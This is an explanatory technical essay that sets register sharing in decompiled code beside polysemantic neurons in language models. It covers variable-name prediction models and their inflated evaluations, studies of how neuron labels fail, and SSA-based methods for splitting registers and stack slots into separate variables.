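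### How models that predict names inherit the fault

Models such as DIRE, DIRTY and VARBERT suggest one name for each decompiler variable. If the decompiler has merged `len`, `i` and `err`, the model's input has one variable that the code compares with 64, uses as an array index and passes to a logging function. Any name the model suggests will be wrong for at least one of the three.

Training data is also hard to prepare, because each decompiler variable must be paired with the name the programmer gave it. *Analyzing, Understanding, and Improving Variable Name Prediction in Decompiled Binary Code* (Bajaj, 2021), a master's thesis, describes how this was done for DIRE. Each program was decompiled twice, with and without debug information. The two decompilations can differ in structure, and the decompiler adds intermediate variables of its own, so variables were matched by the positions of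 the instructions that use them and by the operations those instructions perform.

This matching left large gaps. Bajaj found that 47 million (53%) of the 88 million variables in DIRE's training set had placeholder names such as `v1`, so DIRE learned to predict placeholders as well as real names. Pal and colleagues found similar gaps in the data for DIRTY, which also predicts types and used similar methods to build its data.

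For VARBERT, Pal and colleagues replaced each type in the debug information with a generic one of the same size and kept the names, instead of relying on rules to match variables. Types alter the decompiler's output, which is one reason variables are hard to match between a program with debug information and its stripped version. With generic types, the decompiled code was almost identical to that of the stripped program apart from the names, so they could match the variables closely. In random samples of 5,000 functions from each data set, 75% of the variables in VARBERT's unoptimised Hex-Rays data had a programmer's name, compared with 62% for DIRTY and 56% for DIRE.

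In optimised code, where compilers share registers most, both Hex-Rays and Ghidra often lost the names of register variables even when the debug information contained them. Pal and colleagues fixed this for Hex-Rays. They write that Ghidra frequently merged different source variables into one. They labelled these merged variables "extraneous" in their data, the label they used for variables the programmer never wrote.

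That label covers two opposite faults. An extraneous variable is normally a surplus copy introduced by the decompiler, and Pal and colleagues suggest folding such variables into the real ones to make the code more readable. A merged variable stands for too many source variables, so it needs splitting. A tool that followed the label and folded it into yet another variable would make the result worse.

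Published accuracy figures for names also leave out merged variables, because they cover only variables that the data marks as human-created. They therefore don't show how often a model gives a name like `len` to a variable that also holds an index and an error code.

The older scores are even less informative on this point because DIRE and DIRTY handled only unoptimised code. Without optimisation, compilers mostly give each variable its own stack slot, so there was little sharing for these models to get wrong. Their scores were also inflated. DIRTY's evaluation counted a prediction of `v2` as correct when the variable's recorded name was `v2`. On Pal and colleagues' data, removing such cases cut DIRTY's accuracy from 38.0% to 18.6%. Bajaj found that when DIRE failed to produce a name, its code substituted the original one and counted it as correct.

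VARBERT's accuracy of about 54% on optimised programs, published in 2024, was measured on functions it had not seen in training, but it could have seen other functions from the same programs. When Pal and colleagues kept whole programs out of the training data, accuracy fell to 42.4% on Hex-Rays output and 40.5% on Ghidra output. The score requires an exact match, so some of the errors are harmless. For example, VARBERT's suggestion of `enable` for a variable that the programmer had called `enabled` counts as a failure, although it would be unlikely to mislead a reader.

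Both problems are probably worst in longer functions. Bajaj found that DIRE's accuracy fell as the number of variables in a function grew, and that functions with up to 20 variables made up 98% of its data. Compilers also have more reason to reuse registers in functions with many variables.

### Faults that involve variables

Counting merged variables would require people to compare decompiled code with its source, as Dramko and colleagues did. They randomly sampled 200 functions from open-source C projects and decompiled them with Hex-Rays. They used 100 to develop a list of faults, then used the list to label the other 100 and ten additional, longer functions. To test whether the list held for other tools, they decompiled 25 of the functions again with Ghidra, RetDec and angr. The finished list has 15 main categories and 52 labels in all.

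Their category "unaligned variable" covers both extra variables in the decompiled code and variables missing from it. For all four decompilers, extra variables greatly outnumbered missing ones. Related faults include splitting a structure into separate variables and returning a value that the source function doesn't return. The table shows how often some of these faults occurred in the 25 functions.

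| Fault | Hex-Rays | Ghidra | RetDec | angr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra variable | 14 | 16 | 24 | 16 |
| Extra variable that duplicates another | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Value returned where the source returns none | 11 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| No value returned where the source returns one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If a decompiler merges two source variables into one, one of them would presumably count as missing, since only one can be matched to the decompiled variable. But a decompiler can also remove a variable harmlessly, by writing `bar(foo())` where the programmer stored the result of `foo` before passing it to `bar`. A count of missing variables would include both cases, and the published comparison doesn't report that count anyway.

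The third row of the table shows another effect of using one register for two purposes. On x86 processors, functions usually return their result in `eax` or its 64-bit form `rax`, but compiled code also uses that register for ordinary calculations. When a function ends, the register may contain a leftover value that no caller will read. If a decompiler mistakes this value for a result, it declares a variable for it, which Hex-Rays often names `result`. The structure-filling function above returns nothing in its source, yet its decompiled version ends with `return result`, where `result` is a copy of `a1`. Ghidra did not make this mistake in any of the 25 functions, but it once left out a real return value.

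Dramko and colleagues did not label wrong names, because these vastly outnumbered the other faults and had already received a lot of study. Their figures therefore cover the decompiler's choice of variables but not the names given to them. The figures are also small, and the researchers caution that they may not generalise. Most of the functions were short, so the sample may contain less register sharing than typical programs do. The researchers agreed well on which lines had a fault, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 in the final round, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Average agreement on the individual labels was lower, at 0.58.

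### What names do for readers

Pal and colleagues tested VARBERT's names in a reader study that 27 students with training in reverse engineering finished. Each student saw 13 decompiled functions, some with VARBERT's names and some with placeholders, and chose the best of four descriptions of what each function did. They chose correctly 66.7% of the time with VARBERT's names and 55.5% of the time with placeholders. They took 110 seconds per question with VARBERT's names and 124 with placeholders. All but one said that meaningful names made the functions easier to understand.

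The benefit varied with experience. The 19 novices improved from 47% to 60%. The four experts went from 84% to 100% but were no faster, and four people are too few to establish much.

However, the researchers included only functions for which the model had got at least 75% of the names right. The study therefore measured how much mostly correct names add to code with placeholders, but not how much harm a wrong name does. A placeholder like `v2` leaves the reader to work out what the variable is, but calling an error code `len` misleads them.

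It may also matter whether a fixed rule or a learned model produced the wrong name. Dramko and colleagues prefer fixed rules where both would work, because a tool that makes predictable mistakes is easier to understand and so to trust. They quote a reverse engineer from an earlier interview study who said that Hex-Rays "is only wrong in specific ways". An analyst can learn that a variable called `result` may be a leftover in a register, but a model's names offer no such pattern to learn, and a wrong one can look as plausible as a right one.

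To measure the harm, an experiment would need three versions of each function: one with placeholders, one with the correct names, and one where the name given to a shared register fits only one of its variables. The version of `send_block` above would work as the third version, with a question about what `transmit` returns.

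## Signs of a polysemantic neuron, and the wrong labels that follow when they are missed

An analyst who suspects that a register holds several variables can list every instruction that reads or writes it, and a break in the data flow proves that two live ranges are separate. Researchers have no comparable proof for a neuron, which produces one number for each input. They have to judge from a sample of inputs whether that number always stands for the same feature, and the sample is usually small and contains only the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly.

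### Labelling from the strongest examples

Researchers usually label a neuron from the inputs that activate it most. In a language model, they record its activation on each token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text, then ask a person or another language model what the few excerpts with the highest activations have in common. This takes little effort and often turns up a clear pattern, but a polysemantic neuron may respond much more strongly to one feature than to another, so those excerpts may show only the stronger one.

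Suppose a researcher records a neuron's activation on a million tokens. It is 1.0 on 100 tokens of kind A, such as chemical formulas, 0.6 on 10,000 tokens of kind B, such as the names of sports teams, and zero on the rest.

| Kind of token | Tokens | Activation | Share of all firings | Share of the 20 strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chemical formulas) | 100 | 1.0 | 1% | 100% |
| B (team names) | 10,000 | 0.6 | 99% | 0% |
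| All others | 989,900 | 0 | none | 0% |

The label "chemical formulas" covers only about 1% of the tokens on which the neuron fires. A researcher reading down the list would see only formulas in the first 100 examples, and a search for formulas on which the neuron stays silent would find none. The mistake shows up only when someone compares the label with the neuron's activation on all the text. If we predict 1 for every formula and 0 for everything else, the correlation with the real activations is 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

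The choice of text also matters. If the collection consisted of chemistry papers, it might contain no team names, and then reading all of it would not reveal kind B.

### A meaning that changed with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described a real case of this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The final layer of BERT, a language model from Google, turns each sentence into 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, a question-answering set based on Wikipedia, a general sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

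Neuron 221 seemed easy to label until its strongest activations were compared across three text collections. The Quora sentences that activated it most all asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering set began with a date, such as 16 June 2006 or 15 September 1940, and described events. Those from the novels were about characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Any one collection would have supported a confident label, but the three labels have nothing in common.

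To find out how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly and others contained random sentences, and the annotators weren't told which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets but in only 14% of the random ones, so they were mostly not imagining the patterns. But the patterns depended on which collection the sentences came from, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

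Another result from the same experiment is a reason not to conclude that the average neuron in BERT's final layer represents two or three features. The annotators also read the sentences that most strongly activated 33 random directions, each of which combined the layer's 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions. They found patterns in 82% of these directions, about as often as for neurons. This supports the warning from Sharkey and colleagues that even an arbitrary direction can have a plausible label.

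Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to the shape of BERT's activation space. Sentences from different collections lie in regions distinct enough that a simple classifier could tell which collection a sentence came from. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbours that resemble each other for reasons unrelated to that direction. The annotators' habits also contributed, since one found about three times as many patterns per direction as another.

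In 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs tested within a single collection, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. This was true in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still more than chance would produce, so some meanings did hold up. The study covers a small number of neurons in one layer of one model, but its advice to test a label on several datasets applies to any network.

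### Labels written by GPT-4

A large model has far too many neurons for people to read examples for each one by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore had GPT-4 read the examples and write a short explanation for each neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some test excerpts, then calculating the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

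OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, gives the results for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, reports that a short explanation captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of these neurons, or 1.7%.

OpenAI says a neuron may score low because it is polysemantic or because it represents one thing that people have no word for. A low score can also come from a poor label, since GPT-4 was a worse labeller than people were. A polysemantic neuron can still score high. By OpenAI's description, a score of 0.8 means that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's *top-activating* behaviour, and in that part of its range the invented neuron looks like a detector of chemical formulas.

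### Two ways for a label to be wrong

A label can wrongly cover inputs on which the neuron doesn't fire or leave out inputs on which it does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's labels for both errors. It used 300 neurons chosen at random from the about 1,700 whose labels had scored 0.8 or more, so these labels were among the best available.

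For each label, the researchers had another model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put each into a sentence. These sentences tested for false positives, where the label implies that the neuron will fire but it doesn't. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. To test for false negatives, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them.

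On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words that their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the words on which the neurons fired. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a class on Wednesday but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron labeled "color-related words" unexpectedly fired in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

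Half of these neurons' firings therefore didn't fit their labels. Polysemanticity would produce this, but so would a label too narrow for a single feature, and the test can't be used to distinguish them. The test was also strict because it counted any activation above zero as a firing, however weak. Even so, this is a poor result for labels that had scored highly on the earlier test.

Huang and colleagues explain that the earlier test missed so much because it used ten excerpts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong for half of what it covers, but the score drops only if a random excerpt contains "2001", which is rare in ordinary text.

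Scoring can miss omitted uses in the same way. With 10,000 team names scattered evenly through the million tokens, five random excerpts of 64 tokens each would include at least one team name about 96% of the time, and the label "chemical formulas" would lose points. With only 500 team names, the random excerpts would include none about 85% of the time. If the chemistry excerpts also had none, the label would get a perfect score despite missing five out of every six firings.

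Vague labels are harder to catch because it is unclear what would count against them. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to". One is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta or flour. Leo Gao first noticed that the explanations were too broad, according to the contribution notes of Bills and colleagues. Asking for one label for a mixed set of examples naturally leads to broad labels, since the examples may share only something very general.

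### What changed in 2025 and 2026

More recent work mostly confirms these problems and tries to measure them on newer models. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Top Activations*, criticise how researchers use paid raters to judge labels. These studies typically show raters only the inputs with the highest activations, which makes the results unreliable because a label based on the strongest examples will tend to pass a test that uses only such examples.

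*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that samples more widely and looks for several patterns per neuron. It collects 1,000 text excerpts from across the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model label each group. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had marked as "possibly monosemantic", meaning that it seemed to respond to a single feature, the five groups included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the articles "a" and "an" before nouns.

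To test the labels, the researchers generated sentences to fit each one and compared the neuron's activation on these and on ordinary text. The score is the chance that a fitting sentence activates the neuron more than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five labels scored 0.85 on average, while the single GPT-4 label scored 0.64.

That comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because taking the best of five scores raises the figure even when the labels are wrong. When the researchers gave neurons labels belonging to other neurons, the best of five still reached 0.65. The average over all five correct labels was also 0.65, about the same as for the single label. A fairer reading is that each new label is about as accurate as the old one, but together they describe more of what the neuron does.

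In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to three newer open models. Their system has a language model list everything that might explain a neuron's strongest activations, then breaks the list into single conditions and groups those with the same meaning. It then rewrites each explanation several times, checking it against the real activations. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

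These figures suggest that polysemantic neurons are also common in recent models, but the figures aren't a count of features, because they depend on how finely the language model words the conditions and on the rule for grouping them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of text samples may also affect the result. Even after rewriting, the labels are far from exact. The correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, which is 0.05 to 0.10 higher than for the first drafts.

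Splitting neurons first doesn't automatically solve the labelling problem. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that automatic labels for sparse autoencoder latents also tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. Still, most of the field no longer treats the neuron as the thing to label. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a shift towards features spread across many neurons.

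### Checks that reveal sharing

Four checks can each reveal a second use of a single neuron, and each can miss things that another would catch. They can't prove that there is no second use, because the sample may always lack the input that would reveal it. A second use is easier to rule out for a register because a function has a limited number of instructions and the analyst can read them all.

**Sampling the whole activation range.** The researcher divides the neuron's activations into bands and reads some examples from each. For the invented neuron, a few examples per band would be enough, because the band around 1.0 would contain only formulas and the band around 0.6 only team names. Purely random sampling would work less well, because a sample of 20 firings would have an 82% chance of containing no formulas. The researcher would then make the opposite mistake and label the neuron as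 responding only to team names.

GPT-2 XL neurons can be checked this way without running the model, because OpenAI released examples from several parts of each neuron's activation range as well as the strongest ones. Weaker activations also matter. *Linear explanations for individual neurons*, a 2024 study, found that a neuron's effect on the output was spread quite evenly over all inputs, so the few strongest activations account for only a small part of it.

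**Grouping the inputs by meaning.** If the activating inputs fall into unrelated groups, the neuron is probably polysemantic. However, a program set to produce five groups will do so whatever the data, so the researcher has to check whether the groups differ in meaning. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, one neuron's five groups nearly all concerned units of time, which suggests a single feature. PRISM scores how much the groups differ by measuring how similar their labels are.

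Seemingly unrelated groups may also have something in common that nobody has thought of. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, discusses a neuron that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. If the neuron detects sleekness, it should also respond to other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. According to the site, researchers have run experiments of this kind and found that such neurons respond only to cats and cars.

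**Changing the dataset** exposed neuron 221. It can find uses that the other checks can't, because the original text may not contain them. It is easy to neglect. The PRISM study drew all its excerpts from one collection of web pages and lists this among its limitations. Liu and colleagues used two sources, web pages and conversations with chatbots. The new text should be of a different kind from the old, since a second sample of web pages would probably have the same gaps as the first.

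A related check is to write sentences that closely resemble the activating ones and see whether the neuron does not activate. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* uses such near misses to catch labels that are too broad. They would do little for the invented neuron, because sentences that closely resemble the chemistry ones would never lead the researcher to sport.

**Examining effects on the output.** The checks so far cover only what makes a neuron fire. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to keep count of sentences. The inputs would look the same in both cases, so researchers change the neuron's activation while the network is running and watch what happens to the output.

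Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's neuron labels with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced a neuron's activation with the value it had for the same prompt about the year 2000. If the neuron carried the year, the network should then answer 2001. On most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4 had labelled with the relevant concept did no better than neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activation tracked the relevant words in the test sentences did much better, but only in groups. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

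This limits the check for individual neurons, since a neuron that shares its features with many others may have little visible effect alone. The check can still provide a clue, because a neuron always passes its activation on through the same weights. It therefore pushes the next layer in the same direction on team names as on formulas, but 40% less strongly. If raising its activation makes words about sport more likely, "chemical formulas" is at best an incomplete label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) turns this check into a score for labels, which rates how well a person or model can interpret the effects of changing a feature. The researchers found that this score explained some features that other scores missed.

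### The same errors in both fields

Labels also affect how researchers read the connections between neurons. Suppose one neuron responds to cats and cars, and a neuron in the next layer responds to whiskers and wheels, with a strong positive weight between them. The weight makes sense for cats with whiskers and for cars with wheels. But a researcher who has labelled the first neuron "cats" and the second "wheels" will conclude that the network associates cats with wheels. With two features per neuron, one weight covers four possible links between features. AISafety.info gives the figure as 25 for two neurons with five features each.

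The name `len` creates the same kind of false link in `send_block`. The table lists this error with the others that missed sharing can cause.

| Error | Register `r2` in `send_block` | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A name taken from one use | `len`, for a register that later holds a position and an error code | "Chemical formulas", for a neuron that fires 100 times as often on team names |
| A vague name that covers all uses | `value`, which fits all three variables and explains none of them | "Specialised terms", which fits formulas and team names and a great deal on which the neuron never fires |
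| A false link between unrelated parts | The caller's byte count seems to reach `finish` | Cats seem to be linked to wheels, because the weight that joins cars to wheels also joins cats to wheels |
| A wrong prediction of behaviour | The reader expects the log to show how many bytes went out, but it shows an error code | The researcher expects that switching the neuron off will affect only text about chemistry, but it also affects text about sport |

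## Splitting registers and stack slots into variables

All four errors with `r2` come from giving three variables one name, so the variables have to be separated before anyone names them. For registers, decompilers can do this with a fixed procedure. Compiler writers use SSA form to make programs easier to optimise, and *Type-Based Decompilation* (Mycroft, 1999) uses it to undo register colouring.

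### The procedure on `send_block`

The decompiler numbers every write to the register and adds phi-functions where paths meet. It then groups the versions that phi-functions connect, gives each group a variable, and translates the program back into ordinary code. The first two steps turn `send_block` into the listing below, which keeps the line numbers of the source. (`buf` has `r1` to itself, so `r1` needs no numbers.)

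```
 1  r2_1 = value from the caller
 2  if r2_1 > 64
 3      r2_2 = 64
 4  r2_3 = phi(r2_1, r2_2)
    pad_to_64(r1, r2_3)
 5  r2_4 = 0
 6  r2_5 = phi(r2_4, r2_6)
 7  r1[r2_5] = r1[r2_5] ^ 0x5A
 8  r2_6 = r2_5 + 1
 9  if r2_6 < 64, go back to 6
10  r2_7 = transmit(r1)
11  log_result(r2_7)
12  return finish(r1, r2_7)
```

The code writes to `r2` in five places, counting the value that the caller leaves there, and each write creates a version. A read normally gets the version number of the last write before it. Line 4 has two candidates, because the program may have run line 3 or skipped it. The phi-function there creates a new version, `r2_3`, which equals `r2_2` if the program ran line 3 and `r2_1` if it did not. Line 6 also needs a phi-function, since the program enters the loop from line 5 the first time and from line 9 afterwards. The five writes and two phi-functions create seven versions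 in total.

According to Van Emmerik, a location needs a phi-function only where more than one of its versions arrives. If a decompiler put one for every register at every point where paths meet, most would be useless. The usual way to find the points that need one is to compute the dominance frontier of each write, which is the set of points where paths through the write first meet paths that avoid it. The frontier of the write on line 3 is line 4. The frontier of the write on line 8 is line 6, which the program can also reach from line 5 without having run line 8. Line 10 needs no phi-function, because the program can reach it only from line 9 and only `r2_6` arrives.

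Grouping is then a matter of following the phi-functions.

| Versions | What connects them | Variable |
|---|---|---|
| `r2_1`, `r2_2`, `r2_3` | the phi-function on line 4 | `len` |
| `r2_4`, `r2_5`, `r2_6` | the phi-function on line 6 | `i` |
| `r2_7` | nothing | `err` |

No phi-function connects two groups, so no read can receive a value from more than one of them. The decompiler can therefore declare three variables without changing what the program does. It would give them placeholder names such as `v1`, `v2` and `v3`, and the analyst could then rename each based on its own uses. The number that the function limits to 64 and passes to `pad_to_64` looks like a length. The one that increases by one and selects a byte looks like a position. The third is whatever `transmit` returns, which the analyst can look up in `transmit`, and the uses of the other two no longer make it look like a length.

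### Translating back

The simplest way out of SSA form is to drop the version numbers and delete the phi-functions. Boissinot, Darte and colleagues (2008) state in *Revisiting Out-of-SSA Translation for Correctness, Code Quality, and Efficiency* that this is safe as long as the versions connected by phi-functions don't have overlapping live ranges. They don't overlap right after conversion to SSA form, so `send_block` would translate back correctly at that point, with three variables in place of `r2`.

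Decompilers usually do more work before translating out of SSA form, because the form makes other steps easier. One such step is expression propagation, Van Emmerik's term for rebuilding longer expressions from the small steps of machine code by replacing a variable with the expression that produced it. In ordinary code, the decompiler first has to check that no instruction has changed any part of the expression since it was computed. Registers in SSA form don't need this check, because a version never changes.

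The trouble comes in loops. On line 9 of the listing, a decompiler may replace `r2_6` with `r2_5 + 1`:

```
 8  r2_6 = r2_5 + 1
 9  if r2_5 + 1 < 64, go back to 6
```

This is still correct, but the two versions now overlap. The test on line 9 needs `r2_5`, and the next round of the loop needs `r2_6`. If the decompiler drops the numbers anyway, the loop adds one to `i` and then tests whether `i + 1` is below 64. It stops after 63 rounds and leaves the last byte unscrambled. To avoid this, the decompiler has to keep the old value in an extra variable:

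```
do {
    buf[i] = buf[i] ^ 0x5A;
    old = i;
    i = i + 1;
} while (old + 1 < 64);
```

Boissinot and colleagues found a closely related error in the compiler method they based their own on. That method adds copy instructions at the end of a block to keep versions apart. The copies have to go before the block's final branch, but the method does not check whether the branch still reads an older version. Boissinot and colleagues write that nobody had mentioned the problem before.

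Extra variables like `old` are correct but make the output harder to read, and each one needs a name. In Van Emmerik's n-choose-r example, a decompiler that propagated expressions without limit produced six extra assignments in the main loop. He avoids this with a rule that, inside a loop, the decompiler does not move an expression past a statement that reads and writes the same location, such as `i = i + 1`, if the expression depends on the old value.

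### Starting from a coloured graph

Assigning variables to versions resembles register allocation, and Van Emmerik compares the two in detail. Compilers and decompilers both build a graph with an edge between any two versions whose live ranges overlap, and try to use as few registers or variables as possible.

However, a compiler's graph starts with almost no colours, while a decompiler's starts fully coloured because every version already has the label of its register. The compiler has to colour the graph with K colours, and only a few dots are fixed in advance, for example because a function has to return its result in a particular register. The decompiler's graph may have two overlapping versions in the same colour, and the decompiler has to remove these conflicts. It can declare as many variables as it likes, so it never has to spill. A compiler merges live ranges to save copy instructions,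 but a decompiler must sometimes split them and accept more copies.

`send_block` shows why removing inconsistencies isn't enough for naming. In the first SSA listing, all seven versions have the colour `r2` and none of them overlap. The graph is consistent, so a decompiler that only repairs inconsistencies will print one variable for `len`, `i` and `err`. This gives the misleading version in which `transmit` seems to return a length. Once the decompiler has changed line 9, `r2_5` and `r2_6` overlap and the same rule forces a split, but the split falls inside the loop counter. The output then has two variables for the loop position and still has a single variable for the unrelated `len`, `i` and `err`.

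Van Emmerik's other trigger for splitting, a conflict of types, doesn't arise in `send_block`. Only the grouping by phi-functions separates the three variables.

### Splitting first, then types

Where the types do differ, splitting makes it possible to work them out. Mycroft begins with a function of four instructions, in which `r0` and `r1` hold the two arguments and `r0` also holds the result:

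```
ld.w 4[r0], r0     load the number 4 bytes past the address in r0
mul  r0, r0, r0    multiply that number by itself
xor  r0, r1, r0    XOR the product with the second argument
ret                return r0
```

If a decompiler treats `r0` as one variable, it has to declare the variable as an integer, because the code multiplies it. The first line then needs a cast, `*(int *)(r0 + 4)`, to turn the integer into an address.

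Mycroft gives each live range its own name, and calls the three new ones `r0a`, `r0b` and `r0c`. The argument `r0` is now separate from the numbers that come after it, so it can have the type `int *`, the address of an integer. An `int` takes up four bytes here, so the number four bytes past the address is the second one, `r0[1]`:

```
int f(int *r0, int r1) {
    int r0a = r0[1];
    int r0b = r0a * r0a;
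    int r0c = r1 ^ r0b;
    return r0c; }
```

The code uses `r0b` and `r0c` only once each, so the decompiler can fold them into a single line, `return r1 ^ (r0a * r0a)`. Of the four values that passed through `r0`, only the address and the number loaded from it still need names.

Mycroft's system finds types by collecting a requirement from each instruction. For example, an XOR needs integers, and a load at offset 4 needs an address with a 32-bit value stored four bytes past it. The system attaches these requirements to versions, so a requirement on the address no longer clashes with one on the product.

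A longer example in Mycroft's article adds up the numbers in a linked list. `r0` holds the address of the current record, and at the end the code copies the total into `r0` to return it. In SSA form, a phi-function at the top of the loop connects the three versions of `r0` that hold the position in the list. The total is a fourth version, unconnected to them. The code loads a number from the start of each record and the next position from four bytes further on. The record must therefore contain the address of another record of the same kind. From this, the system declares a structure type without using the source code.

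Even after splitting, some types can remain ambiguous. The total in that function starts at zero, which in C can also be the null pointer, and adding an integer to an address gives an address. The requirements therefore have a second solution in which the function returns an address instead of a sum. Mycroft believed that a special pointer type that doesn't allow arithmetic would rule this out, but had not tried it. Mycroft also had no results for large programs, so the examples show how the method works but are little evidence of how often it succeeds.

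Another of Mycroft's examples marks the limit of splitting:

```
ld.w 4[r0], r1     load the number 4 bytes past the address in r0
xor  r1, r0, r0    XOR that number with the address itself
ret                return r0
```

The load uses `r0` as an address, while the XOR uses it as an integer. Both instructions read the value that the caller supplied, so both reads belong to one live range. SSA form gives the XOR's result its own version, but this does not resolve the conflict. The decompiler can declare the argument as a `union` of an integer and an address, or give it one type and cast it to the other. Mycroft prefers to declare it as the address of a structure and cast it to an integer for the XOR, since C programmers rarely write the `union` and the C standard does not strictly allow this use of it.

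The argument does not need to be split for naming, because it is a single value, an address that the code also treats as a number. A name that describes the address is right in both places.

### Splitting without SSA form

A decompiler can find the same groups without building SSA form. purplesyringa's *Splitting independent variables without SSA* describes a method for decompiling Java bytecode, the instruction format that Java programs compile to. Bytecode keeps its intermediate values on a stack, and the decompiler starts by giving each stack height its own variable. Unrelated values, possibly of different types, pass through the same height, just as they pass through the same register.

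The method's basic rule is that all writes that can reach a given read must belong to the same variable. For each read, the decompiler searches backwards along each program path until it finds a write. It then merges these writes into one set using union-find, a standard data structure for joining sets quickly.

For `r2` in `send_block`, the method starts with the five writes and no phi-functions. The read on line 4 can get either the caller's value or the 64 from line 3, so the method joins those two writes. The reads on lines 7 and 8 can get either the 0 from line 5 or the sum from line 8, so it joins those as well. The reads on lines 11 and 12 get only the result of `transmit`. This leaves the same three sets that the phi-functions gave.

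The sets show which writes belong together but not which write supplies the value for a particular read. A decompiler needs that information before it can fold one expression into another, so purplesyringa runs a second search to find it. On a Minecraft server program, all the passes written so far took 600 milliseconds and 11 MiB of memory. The post gives no timing for an SSA-based version of the same decompiler, so the claim that this method is faster in practice rests on purplesyringa's judgement.

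### Stack slots and their addresses

Any instruction that uses `r2` contains the label `r2`, so a decompiler can list every read and write of a register. Stack slots are harder to track because an instruction can reach one through any register that holds its address. Two expressions that refer to the same memory location are called aliases, and SSA form gives wrong results if the decompiler misses them.

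Van Emmerik's example uses a block of eight bytes that the program requests while it runs. In simplified form:

```
eax = address of the new block
esi = eax
edi = eax + 4
memory[esi + 4] = A
memory[edi] = B
print memory[esi + 4]
```

Both writes go to the same four bytes, so the program prints B. A decompiler that numbers the versions of `memory[esi + 4]` and `memory[edi]` separately will treat them as two locations and conclude that the program prints A.

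His remedy is to propagate register expressions first and number memory afterwards. Both addresses then become `eax + 4`, so the decompiler can detect that the second write replaces the first. The decompiler may also need other results before it numbers memory. For instance, if a function reaches its slots through `ebp`, the expression `ebp + 8` refers to the same slot before and after a call only if the call leaves `ebp` unchanged. When a function calls itself, the decompiler cannot look up whether the call preserves `ebp`, because it has not finished analysing that function.

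LLVM avoids the problem by leaving memory out of SSA form, but a decompiler has to turn at least the stack slots into variables. Van Emmerik's solution is to number only the slots whose addresses never escape from the function. An address escapes if other code can get access to it, for example because the function passes it to another function or stores it in a global variable. Finding which addresses escape is called escape analysis.

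The reused argument slot in `close_last`, the function from Noonan and colleagues, is easy to split as long as nothing else has the slot's address. Writing the file number to the slot then starts a new version, and the decompiler can give the number its own variable.

Van Emmerik's slot holds the number 5, then a function's address and then the letter "a". It is harder to split because the program copies the slot's address into `edi` at the start, and what the decompiler can do depends on where that address goes from there.

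If the address stays inside the function, every access is visible. The data flow breaks at the second and third writes, so the slot holds three variables in turn: an integer `i`, a function pointer `p` and a character `c`. The program reads through `edi` only after the character is written, so the decompiler can write `edi = &c`, the address of `c`.

Now suppose that the program passes `edi` to a procedure called `proc1`. If `proc1` only reads the slot, it will find the integer, and `edi` should have been the address of `i`. But `proc1` might also write a value of any type there. It might even save the address in a global variable, and a later procedure might use it when the slot holds the letter. Three separate variables would have three separate addresses, and no single one would be right for all of these cases. The safe choice is to keep them at one address in a `union`:

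```
union { int i; void (*p)(void); char c; } slot;
```

The output is then correct, and each use still has a field name, although the decompiler has not separated the variables. Analysts also do this by hand. In 2018, a forum user asked about a slot that Hex-Rays had left as one variable (Zhentar, in *How do I resolve IDA Pro Hex-Rays aliased local variables*), and another replied that he usually adds structures with unions to make such code slightly more readable.

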